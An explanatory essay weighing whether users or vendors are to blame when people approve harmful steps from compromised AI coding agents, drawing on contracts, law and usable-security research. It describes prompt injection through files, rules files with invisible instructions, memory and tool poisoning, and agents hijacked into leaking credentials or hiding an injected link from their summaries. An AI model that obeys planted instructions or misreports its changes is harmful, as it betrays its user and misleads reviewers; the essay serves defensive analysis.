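# Users or design: who is to blame when people trust a compromised AI assistant

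## How an AI assistant is compromised and what it means to blame someone

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer questions and carry out tasks that a person gives it in ordinary language. An attacker can turn the assistant against its user, for example by hiding instructions in a file that it reads. The assistant still works much as before, but some of its output or actions serve the attacker, and the user often accepts what it proposes. When this causes harm, some people blame the user who approved the harmful step, some blame the company that designed the assistant, and others blame the vendor, the employer and the user together.

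An AI assistant is compromised when someone who stands to gain from the result has tampered with its instructions, data, tools or model. This differs from an ordinary mistake that nobody wanted, such as an LLM citing a function that does not exist. A compromise therefore always involves a wrongdoer, but usually an anonymous one whom nobody can sue or dismiss, so the argument about blame is mostly among people who meant no harm.

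### Agents and the four places of compromise

An assistant that only writes text leaves any action to its user. An agent is an assistant that takes actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending mail. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the same distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use, and agentic AI, which connects a model to other software so that it can act without a person stepping in. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's working cycle. The model plans a step, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates its memory and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal. A coding agent fixing a bug might search the project, open some files, change a line, run the tests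 and read the error messages, repeating these steps many times. Each cycle brings in text that the user did not write and may never see.

One way to compromise an AI assistant is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the assistant reads and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the application, which it does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that a database can keep commands separate from the data people enter, but an LLM receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. He therefore doubts that developers will ever fully fix the weakness. According to the survey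 *SoK* (2026), attackers typically need only to supply input or host content that the agent will fetch.

An attacker can also compromise an assistant through its memory. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next or look things up in a store of documents, and a false entry there can change what the agent does in later sessions, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. By then the page or email that carried the entry may be gone, and the user sees nothing odd on the screen.

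The third route is through tools and extensions, which are often made by third parties. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one, or take over a tool that organisations already use. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's powers, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under the agent's own identity.

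Lastly, the attacker can tamper with the model itself. *SoK* lists model weights (the numbers that training produces) and datasets among the targets of supply-chain attacks, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that poisoned training data can bias an agent's decisions. A user of such a model could check every file and tool and still find nothing wrong.

How much a user could have noticed therefore depends heavily on where the attacker got in. Li and colleagues, surveying earlier security research, judge that the most common attacks come through the material an agent reads. Blaming the user is also most plausible for these attacks, since the user could, in principle, have opened the file containing the planted text.

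### The approved command

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. While reading the project's files, the agent opens a text file that came from outside and contains instructions planted by an attacker. The agent follows them and proposes running a setup script. The developer sees a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action before the agent carries it out. The command looks like many others the developer has seen that day, and the developer approves it. The agent fixes the bug, but the script also sends the credentials stored on the machine (passwords and access keys) to the attacker.

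Something close to this nearly happened in October 2026. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) recounts that the company Forever Security reported finding a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not establish how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

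The approval step in the example is ordinary too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined ask users to approve individual operations, and note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. Such prompts are one way of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or can stop what an automated system does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects. A one-line command to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

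One way to read these events is that the safeguard worked and the developer was careless. The agent stopped and asked for approval, with the command on the screen and the script on the disk, and the developer could have refused. Like any developer, they knew what an unfamiliar script can do, and a few minutes' reading might have been enough to spot the problem. Instead they approved the prompt as they had approved all the earlier ones. Part of what went wrong was automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect other evidence that it is wrong. But on this reading the developer is still at fault.

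The other account starts earlier, when a vendor built a program that reads text from strangers and also has the developer's own permissions on the machine, with no reliable barrier between the two. A stranger then chose the command by writing text that the program read. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: someone without authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should limit what the surrounding system can do, whatever the model proposes. hiblick (2026), in *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, compares such limits to a valet key, which starts the car but does not open the boot. The agent did not need the credentials to fix the bug, so with such limits it would have had no access to them and could not have leaked them. Without those limits, the only safeguard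 was a prompt that did not show where the command had come from.

Both accounts are factually accurate. The first takes the agent's design as given and focuses on how the developer used it, while the second accepts that developers are busy and focuses on what the vendor built for them.

### Why this is not quite phishing

The careless-click story is persuasive largely because it resembles phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick the recipient into opening a link or giving up a password. Employers have spent years teaching staff to distrust such messages, so the approved command can easily look like one more failure to pay attention in training.

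Li and colleagues, who later ran an experiment with compromised agents, argue that being misled by an agent differs from being phished. A phishing email arrives uninvited, and its recipient has reason to act as a gatekeeper. The user of an agent chose it, gave it a task and is waiting for the result, much as a manager waits for a member of staff, so the user thinks about whether the work is done rather than whether it is safe. A phisher also addresses the victim directly, whereas someone attacking through an agent first corrupts its data, tools or memory, and the harmful proposal then reaches the user during work the user asked for. hiblick describes prompt injection as social engineering aimed at the model. In the running example, the attacker never addresses the developer. The usual warning signs, such as an unknown sender or an unexpected request, are missing because the command comes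 from a program the developer opened and concerns a bug the developer described.

The developer can still be to blame. A permission prompt is a request to stop and consider whether something is safe, which no phishing email contains. But users see it when they are focused on finishing a task, and approving is the quickest way to finish. Li and colleagues offer the contrast as an argument about mindset, drawn largely from earlier writing on online deception. Experiments are needed to find out how often users notice that something is wrong.

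### Four questions in one

"Who is to blame?" sounds like a single question. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separate four senses of responsibility:

- Causal responsibility is being a cause of what happened.
- Role-responsibility is having tasks or duties that come with a position.
- Legal liability is being open to punishment or to an order to pay compensation.
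- Moral responsibility is being answerable for what happened as one's own doing, and perhaps deserving blame for it.

In their account, causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for being liable or morally responsible. Economists of law add a question that is not on Hart's list, which is who could have prevented the harm at least cost. In disputes over compromised assistants, people tend to confuse four questions: who caused the harm, who could have prevented it at least cost, who failed in a duty, and who must pay.

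A few more details show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the developer's employer forbids running agents on machines that hold live credentials, the team lead who set up this machine ignored the rule, and the vendor's default settings let the agent read every file the user can read.

Asking what caused the leak does not help much in assigning blame, because it had too many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The attacker's file, the vendor's default, the team lead's shortcut and the developer's approval all pass, because the credentials would not have leaked if any one of them had been missing. The attacker differs from the others only in having intended the leak.

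The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes a test associated with the jurist Richard Posner, under which a risk is excessive if reducing it would cost less than the expected harm. A precaution is worth taking when B < p × L, where B is its cost, p the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose one routine-looking command in 100,000 is malicious and a leak costs $200,000. The expected loss per command is then $2. Five minutes of careful reading by a developer whose time costs $60 an hour comes to $5, so reading is not worth the cost, even if it catches every attack. At one malicious command in 10,000, the expected loss rises to $20 and reading is worth the cost. Even then, the vendor may be able to prevent the harm for less, because it can change a default once for all its customers.

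Legal scholars call the party in that position the cheapest cost avoider. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) applies the idea to AI companies using a US Supreme Court case about turbines. The manufacturer sold the turbines without the asbestos gaskets that others later added, but the court held that it could still be responsible for failing to warn, as it was often better placed to do so. By the same reasoning, an AI company may be responsible for a danger that a third party introduced, and a planted file is roughly that kind of danger. The test does not always favour the user, because Sharkey, in a passage quoted by the law review site Jotwell, has courts ask whether the user or the developer of the AI is better placed to prevent the harm.

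The team lead failed in a duty by breaking a clear rule. It is harder to say whether the developer did too. Under negligence law, people are judged by what a reasonable person would have done, even if they tried their best, so an honest belief that the command was harmless would not settle the matter. In the leading English case, a farmer took well-meant precautions against his hayrick catching fire, but still had to pay for his neighbour's cottages when it did and they burned. But Porter and colleagues hold that a duty is appropriate only if the person can carry it out in practice, with the abilities and support they have. An employer can write "review every command" into a job description, but with dozens of prompts per task, this may be a duty that nobody could perform.

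Someone who did nothing wrong can end up paying. If a customer has a valid claim over the leak, the employer may have to meet it under vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work. The agent cannot pay, since no legal system treats it as a person, so whoever takes on its share of the fault most likely bears the cost, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) observes. A business that the leak harms could also go uncompensated unless a contract protects it, because common-law courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

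That makes the attacker, the vendor, the team lead and the employer the most natural answers to the four questions. The developer heads none of the lists, though most people would think of them first. Porter and colleagues warn that the person nearest to an accident often takes the blame because their failure to step in is the easiest part to see. Their conditions for moral responsibility are that a person caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The developer helped cause the leak and could have pressed "deny". The dispute is over whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the leak, and how much care a person should take with a prompt that looks like all the others.

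## The view that users are responsible for what they approve

On this view, the developer who approved the setup script is more at fault than anyone except the attacker, because nobody else could have stopped it from running at that moment. People who hold this view can accept that the vendor could have built a safer product, but they argue that a developer who uses a powerful tool and keeps the final say over what it does is responsible for those decisions.

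People who hold users responsible base their view on professional duty, the user's knowledge of the task, the user's choice to work without safeguards, and what would happen if vendors paid for every loss.

### What users agree to

Companies that sell coding assistants write this view into their contracts. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, users agree to evaluate the assistant's suggestions themselves and to bear all the risks of using them. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November 2026. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tells users of its AI service that they are "ultimately responsible" for judging whether its outputs are correct and fit for their purposes. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* make the business customer responsible for determining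 where human review is appropriate.

GitHub, the code-hosting company that makes the assistant Copilot, takes a similar position. Its *Application card* for Copilot's agents describes permission prompts as a key safety mechanism on the user's own machine, and says users are responsible for reviewing what the cloud-based agent produces. GitHub's older Copilot terms, preserved by the archive ConductAtlas (2026), leave users with "all responsibility" for their code, including any suggestions they put into it. Those terms still apply to businesses that bought Copilot licences from GitHub before 5 March 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic told users of Claude Code that they were responsible for checking that proposed code and commands were safe before approving them.

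These documents show who holds the view, but they are weak evidence that it is correct. A company drafts its terms partly to limit its liability, and an individual subscriber can only accept them or go without the product.

### The person who signs the work

The argument from professional duty is that someone who signs or ships a piece of work vouches for it to people who will rely on it without checking it themselves. On this view, using a tool to produce the work does not change this, so whoever signs or ships it must answer for all of it, including any part that a machine wrote.

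The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have made user responsibility a rule. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit code. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility" for the contribution. The rule shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, and at first it also asked contributors to label patches made with AI help. In July 2026 a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list removed the labelling requirement but left the human's duties unchanged. The maintainers evidently decided they didn't need to know which tool a contributor had used, as long as a person took responsibility for the code.

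The rule has a practical purpose. Maintainers complain in the same document that they waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A contributor who skips the checking leaves it to a volunteer who knows less about the patch.

Courts treat lawyers similarly. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing an appeal with fabricated quotations, including 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief. He had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and had not read the result before filing it. He told the court he had not known such tools invent sources. The judges held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, wherever it came from, and they imposed no penalty on the maker of ChatGPT.

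Both examples support the argument, but they leave open whether the vendor is also responsible. The fined lawyer was answerable to the court and to his client. The maker of ChatGPT was not a party to the appeal, so the judges had no reason to consider whether it owed anyone anything. The kernel rule likewise governs what a contributor owes the maintainers. A restaurant must answer to its customers for spoiled fish but may still have a claim against the fishmonger. Similarly, a developer can owe colleagues and customers a careful review while the vendor owes the developer a safer product.

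The other difficulty is Porter and colleagues' condition that people must be able to carry out any duty they are given. Anyone with access to a legal database can easily expose an invented citation by looking up the case and finding that it does not exist. Kernel contributors can also do what the maintainers ask, which is to build the fix, run it against a test that reproduces the bug, and drop it if it fails. A developer has no such test for a command that an attacker has disguised. The developer might read the script and still not recognise the address it contacts, or find that it downloads further code that is not yet on the machine.

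People often skip even the easy check. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers did not point out the fabrications either, and the court refused to award them their costs partly for that reason. A defender of the professional-duty argument could say that both law firms were careless. The case also suggests that trained people with a strong motive to find errors can miss ones that take minutes to verify.

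### The replies of 2025

GitHub and Cursor applied the duty to review to a harder case in early 2025. Pillar Security had found that an attacker could hide instructions in rules files, the shared configuration files that tell a coding assistant how to write code for a project. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that the assistant could read the hidden text but a human could not see it. Pillar reported the problem to both companies.

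In Paganini's account on the site Security Affairs, Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a fuller explanation and a demonstration the next day, and on 8 March Cursor repeated that the vulnerability was not on its side. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub's answer is better than it first looks, because the invisible instructions had a visible effect. In Pillar's demonstration, the assistants added a link to an outside script at the end of each web page they wrote, and a developer reading the finished code could have seen it. As the hidden text instructed, the assistants didn't mention the link in their summaries, so anyone who relied on the summary would have missed it. But a developer could have fulfilled a duty to read the code itself, at least for a short page.

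Cursor's answer is harder to defend, because it left users to manage the whole risk, including the configuration file. SC Media reports that Pillar advised developers to inspect such files for invisible characters and to treat them as strictly as executable code. A developer who opened the file in an ordinary editor would have seen only harmless advice about web standards. To find the hidden text, they needed software that reveals invisible characters, which a vendor could supply most easily.

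GitHub soon added such a feature. On 1 May 2025, it began highlighting invisible characters on its website and mentioned Pillar's research in the announcement, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that on 19 June, Cursor added a statement to its terms that users bear all the risks of its suggestions. Schneider does not connect the new wording with Pillar's report.

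### Knowing what the task was

A second argument is that the person best able to tell whether an action is wanted should make the decision and answer for it, and that this person is the user. Whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder, for example, could be part of a clean-up the user asked for, or it could destroy the only copy of their work. The user can know which is true, but the vendor cannot, because it built the agent before anyone set the task.

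Developers seem to judge requests in this way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee would probably decline anything "very unrelated" to what they had asked for. Another recalled an agent in a confined environment asking to delete the machine's main drive. A vendor's general rule could not replace this judgement in every case, since the same request may be absurd in one project and routine in another.

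The argument's weakness is that a compromised agent can propose actions that fit the user's task. Running a setup script is an ordinary step in fixing a bug, and an attacker who wants approval has good reason to choose an ordinary step. The developer in the running example knew what the task was, but that knowledge gave no reason to refuse. The developer didn't know where the command came from, and the vendor was better placed to trace it because its agent had read the file.

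A vendor can also make some decisions without knowing the task. No bug fix, for example, requires sending the machine's passwords to an unknown address. Salerno and colleagues found that 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so a default that kept agents away from credentials would match what that majority already wants. The context argument therefore works best for actions that are right for some tasks and wrong for others, such as deleting files, and has little force for the theft of credentials.

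### Choosing convenience

Some users switch the safeguards off. Vendors can fairly say that they provided the safeguards, labelled the setting that removes them and explained the danger. On this view, an adult who understands a risk and accepts it for their own benefit should bear the result, so a developer who lets the agent run unsupervised to save time should bear the loss when it goes wrong.

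A clause in Cursor's terms follows this logic. Its maker, Anysphere, says it will clearly label any feature that runs code without review, and a user who turns one on assumes all the risks, including data loss and security vulnerabilities. Claude Code has a setting that skips every permission check, and its name begins with the word "dangerously". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using that setting outside an isolated environment. A professional would find it hard to claim they had misunderstood these warnings.

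The argument does not apply to the developer in the running example, who left the prompts on. Blaming that developer on the basis of consent requires treating each click on "approve" as an informed acceptance of the risk in that particular command. This is a much stronger claim than the one about people who turn prompts off, and it is hard to defend when a single task can trigger dozens of prompts. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, and 30 seconds is not long enough to read a script.

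Consent normally counts for less when the alternative is unbearable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests, and another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Someone in that position has to choose between a safeguard that removes much of the agent's benefit and no safeguard.

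Defenders have two replies. The first is that developers have an alternative to both prompts and recklessness: they can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic offers one in Claude Code, partly because it reduces the number of prompts. A developer who knows about the sandbox and leaves it off has made a real choice. This seems right for experienced professionals, but it moves the fault from the approval to the earlier decision about how to set up the machine, which the team lead made in the running example.

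The defender's other reply is that some users do notice, so the others could have done so if they had tried harder. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 22.4% preferred to face every request individually rather than give blanket permission. Experiments with compromised assistants also find some participants who realise that something is wrong. The survey figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are. A larger problem is that one person catching one attack does not show that another person, or even the same person at another time, could have caught it among hundreds of harmless requests. Negligence law uses the standard of a reasonable person, not the most alert one. However, courts have occasionally found a whole trade careless, so the fact that most developers click through does not by itself excuse them.

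A dispute in 2026 was about what counts as a choice. In December 2025, the security company Mindgard had told Cursor about a flaw on Windows that ran a planted program as soon as a developer opened the project folder containing it, without any need to fool an AI model. After Mindgard published the flaw in July 2026, Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* described a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into their environment, while Cursor provides controls. Cursor's bug bounty programme generally excludes problems that depend on malicious material already being in that environment. Cursor pointed customers to an optional control that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode, and apologised for its slow communication with Mindgard.

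Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that people open unfamiliar projects to find out whether they are safe, and that Cursor gave no warning that opening one could run a program. The optional control was off by default, and turning it on disabled the AI features people had bought the product for. Mindgard accepts that users can share responsibility, provided the software shows them the decisions they are supposed to be making. Mindgard has the better argument because, although users choose to open a folder, they cannot consent to a risk that doing so does not normally carry. In August 2026 Cursor changed its editor so that the planted program no longer ran.

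The argument from choice also applies to fewer cases than it once did. Anthropic now starts most Claude Code sessions at a terminal in auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions "instead of you". Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid participants. A user who keeps this default has neither switched off a safeguard nor approved the command that does the damage. The user could still have chosen stricter settings, but a vendor is poorly placed to blame customers for relying on a reviewer that it found to be at least as good as they are.

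### If vendors paid for everything

The last argument is about incentives. People take less care when somebody else will bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard. If vendors had to pay for the damage from every harmful command, users would have less reason to read commands before approving them. Vendors cannot easily tell careful customers from careless ones, so they would raise prices for everyone or remove the powers that make agents useful. Careful users would then lose out because of other people's carelessness. To avoid this, supporters of this view conclude that users should bear at least some of the losses they could have prevented.

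Anysphere comes close to this reasoning in its terms of service. It limits what it will pay a customer to the previous six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and says it would not offer the service on these terms without that limit. Without it, customers might get something like Cursor's restricted mode, which protects them by disabling the agent.

The premise about users is sound but easily overstated. A developer whose credentials leak may lose days of work, a client's trust or a job, and no payment from a vendor fully makes up for that, so they would still have reason to be careful if the vendor covered the financial loss. Moral hazard also applies to vendors. Suppose a developer pays $20 a month and suffers a leak costing $200,000. Under a cap of six months' fees, like Anysphere's, the vendor bears at most $120, or 0.06% of the loss. Apart from the risk to its reputation, the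 vendor has little financial reason to spend money on a safer default. Reputation does have some effect, as GitHub and Cursor both changed their products after public criticism without a court order.

The prediction that vendors would lock everything down is doubtful too. Some protections inconvenience careful users, but others barely affect them. Nobody lost a feature they wanted when Cursor stopped running planted programs from project folders, and careful readers lose nothing when GitHub marks invisible characters. Anthropic presents auto mode as both safer than clicking through prompts and less of an interruption. The moral-hazard argument justifies, at most, making users pay for some losses, whereas the current terms make them pay for roughly all but a few. How to divide the losses is a question for liability law.

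### Developers and consumers

Most of these arguments assume that the user is a professional. A developer can read a script, restore deleted files from version control and ask a colleague for a second opinion. Some workplaces require that second opinion. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, and someone else must review the code. GitHub in effect treats the person who assigned the task as an author, which fits the idea that they answer for the work, but it does not rely on their review alone.

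People with no technical background now use the same tools. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for such readers, tells them that they are responsible for putting guardrails on the agent and should never let it do anything they do not understand, and that they should say no when unsure. The advice is sensible, but someone who cannot read commands would have to refuse most of what the agent proposes to follow the advice strictly. Some users are also young. GitHub accepts account holders from the age of 13 and makes them responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whereas Anysphere requires its users to be adults.

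The argument from professional duty hardly applies to these users, who have no professional training and usually sign nothing that others rely on. The argument from consent is also weaker, because accepting a risk means having some idea of what it is. The argument from context applies better. If an assistant asks to pay an unfamiliar company, the user can recognise without any technical knowledge that they never asked for the payment.

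Consumers can also decide how much to hand over. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, published in October 2026, quotes the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, who would like an assistant to handle his email and bills but does not trust any product on the market to do it. He thinks technology companies rushed these agents out without adequate security, and he advises consumers to be careful about what they share. Someone who ignores such a plain warning and connects their bank account has taken a risk they could understand, even if they could not have spotted the malicious instruction that later emptied it.

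## The view that insecure behaviour is a fault of design

If most employees break a security rule, rather than just one, something is probably wrong with the rule. Researchers in usable security, the field that studies how people cope with passwords, warnings and other protections, have argued along these lines since the 1990s. They hold that people often behave insecurely because a designer gave them a task that few could do well, and that changing the task works better than scolding them. On this view, the developer who approved the setup script did what most people would do with such a prompt, and the vendor should have expected it.

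### Passwords and encryption

In the 1990s, security departments tended to blame weak passwords on careless staff. Adams and Sasse (1999) challenged that assumption in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, using 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the respondents admitted writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Mandatory password changes, which were meant to limit the damage from stolen passwords, led some employees to write them down, making them easier to steal. One employee said he had to because the company made him change his password every month. Others chose a series such as name1, name2 and name3, then wrote down the current one because they found it hard to remember which it was.

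The employees also knew little about the threats they faced. Both companies had stopped generating passwords and let staff choose their own, but they rarely explained what made a password strong. One man thought a stranger was unlikely to guess something like his wife's maiden name. Staff at the construction company, who could see the threats for themselves, took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse concluded that most people behave securely when they see a need for it.

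Much of this evidence comes from employees' accounts of their own behaviour, and people who break a rule have a reason to blame it. Adams and Sasse also did not compare similar staff under stricter and looser rules. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) avoided relying on such accounts by watching people use PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with an attractive interface. PGP users lock a message with the recipient's public key, which anyone may have, and the recipient unlocks it with a private key.

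Twelve experienced email users had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message to five members of an imaginary political campaign. Only a third managed it. Seven participants encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the recipients could not read it. Three sent the secret message unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for these results. The participants were educated, had the manual beside them and were trying to protect the secret. Whitten and Tygar point out that security is usually a secondary goal, since people sit down to send email rather than manage keys, so ordinary users would probably have made less effort. Twelve people are too few to give reliable percentages, but more than 15 years later, pairs of participants in a laboratory still struggled with Mailvelope, a PGP program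 built for webmail. People who tried a different encryption tool, Private WebMail, rated it highly for ease of use, which suggests that encryption does not have to be so hard.

The developer in the running example could have clicked "deny" at the prompt. Unlike PGP's users, who tried to use its protections and failed, the developer did not try. The design argument can excuse the developer only if it also explains why capable people skip protections they could easily use.

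### What attention costs

One explanation is that using them isn't worth the time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in effort every day, while the attack it guards against harms only a few people a year. Advice does more good than harm only if

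ΔCost < Δp × H,

where ΔCost is the extra effort per person, Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. This is much the same comparison as the negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 and Posner later popularised. If advice fails it, then by that test a person who ignores the advice is not careless.

Herley estimated how much people would gain by following security experts' advice to inspect web addresses before typing in a password. The rules for reading an address correctly had become complicated. He put US phishing losses at $60 million a year and the number of American adults online at 180 million, which comes to about 33 cents per person. Even if inspecting addresses prevented every loss, each person would save less in a year than a minimum-wage worker earns in three minutes.

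He then calculated the cost of spending a minute a day on the advice. He valued users' time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage of $7.25, so an hour from all 180 million users was worth about $2.6 billion. A minute a day is roughly six hours a year, so the advice would cost about $15.9 billion a year, some 265 times the losses it was supposed to prevent. Banks also refunded most victims, so users stood to gain even less than 33 cents each.

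The calculation has weak points. Criminals took the $60 million while some people were already being careful, and they might have taken more if everyone had stopped. Herley complains that data on attacks are scarce. The average also hides the fact that most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, though that alone does not make the advice worth following.

Applying the argument to coding agents raises a more serious difficulty. Herley's users were risking their own money or their bank's, but a developer's credentials may open the records of thousands of customers. Skipping the check can then save the developer time but leave the customers worse off. Herley's reasoning excuses people who ignore advice when following it would do more harm than good, counting everyone's losses, but not people who save their own time by shifting the risk to others.

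His argument still puts a burden on whoever designs the prompts. He thought people who wrote security advice treated users' time as if it had no value, and so asked for far too much of it. A vendor that adds one more permission prompt to its agent takes a few seconds of every customer's day, and rarely has to show that the prompt prevents enough harm to justify that time.

### Permissions and warnings

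Android phones once showed a prompt much like the agent's permission prompt. Before installing an app, the user saw a list of what it could do, such as read contacts or send text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install an app on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. In the laboratory, four of 24 participants (17%) looked, ten knew about the list but did not look at it, and ten (42%) did not know it existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The misunderstanding was partly due to the screen, which placed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people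 thought the app could charge their credit card as knew it could make calls.

Three of the ten who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it and had stopped. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. About 90% of apps showed a permission list, and most of those apps were harmless, so users had plenty of practice dismissing these lists.

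Some people did pay attention, and a fifth of the laboratory participants recalled cancelling an installation because of the app's permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect other users by warning them in app reviews, which most participants read. That could work for an app, because everyone who installs it sees the same list of permissions. It would not help the developer in the running example, whose prompt concerned a single command, appeared on only one screen, and had no reviews.

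In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt found that people heed many browser warnings, although many security experts had by then concluded that users ignore them all. Their data covered more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 9.1% of its phishing warnings, compared with 23.2% and 18.0% for Chrome. But when a browser could not confirm a website's identity from its security certificate, people clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

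The gap between the two certificate warnings suggests that design matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of design. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit, which inflated the share of Chrome warnings that people ignored. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its figure left out warnings that people might have taken more seriously. Google's redesign of the Chrome warning provides better evidence. The new version used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice, and after its release the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

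A warning's accuracy probably matters as much as its appearance. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, because the browser checks each site against a list of known dangerous ones. Most certificate warnings come from honest but badly configured websites, and Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved anyone from harm. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error faster and more often than the rarer ones. Nearly half of those who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

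An agent's permission prompts resemble the certificate warnings more than the malware warnings, because almost all of them concern harmless actions. A vendor that knows this research has reason to expect its customers to approve prompts quickly, a habit that researchers on AI agents call approval fatigue.

### The approved command, stage by stage

Designers can look for such failures systematically. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), adapted a model from research on warnings into a checklist for any system that relies on a person to keep it secure. A message has to get through several stages before it changes what someone does, and a failure at any of them can prevent that. The stages can overlap or repeat. The table applies them, slightly condensed, to the approved command.

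| Stage | What has to happen | The approved command |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Nothing blocks, hides or fakes the message | The prompt appears, but it does not mention the planted file |
| Attention | The user notices the message and studies it for long enough | The developer sees the prompt, but it looks like dozens of earlier ones |
| Understanding | The user knows what the message means and how to respond | The developer knows what a setup script is, but not what this one does |
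| Belief and motivation | The user thinks the message deserves an interruption to the task | The earlier prompts were harmless, and the bug is still not fixed |
| Capability | The user has the knowledge, skill and tools to respond | The developer can click "deny", but may have no way to tell that this is the moment for it |
| Behaviour | The user takes the right action and can check the result | The developer approves, the agent fixes the bug, and the leak leaves no visible sign |

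A more conscientious developer would have done better on attention and motivation. The failures of understanding and capability are harder to blame on the developer, because the prompt didn't show where the command came from, and even reading the script might not have exposed the attack. Cranor added capability to the older model because she had seen people blamed for failing at tasks they weren't capable of.

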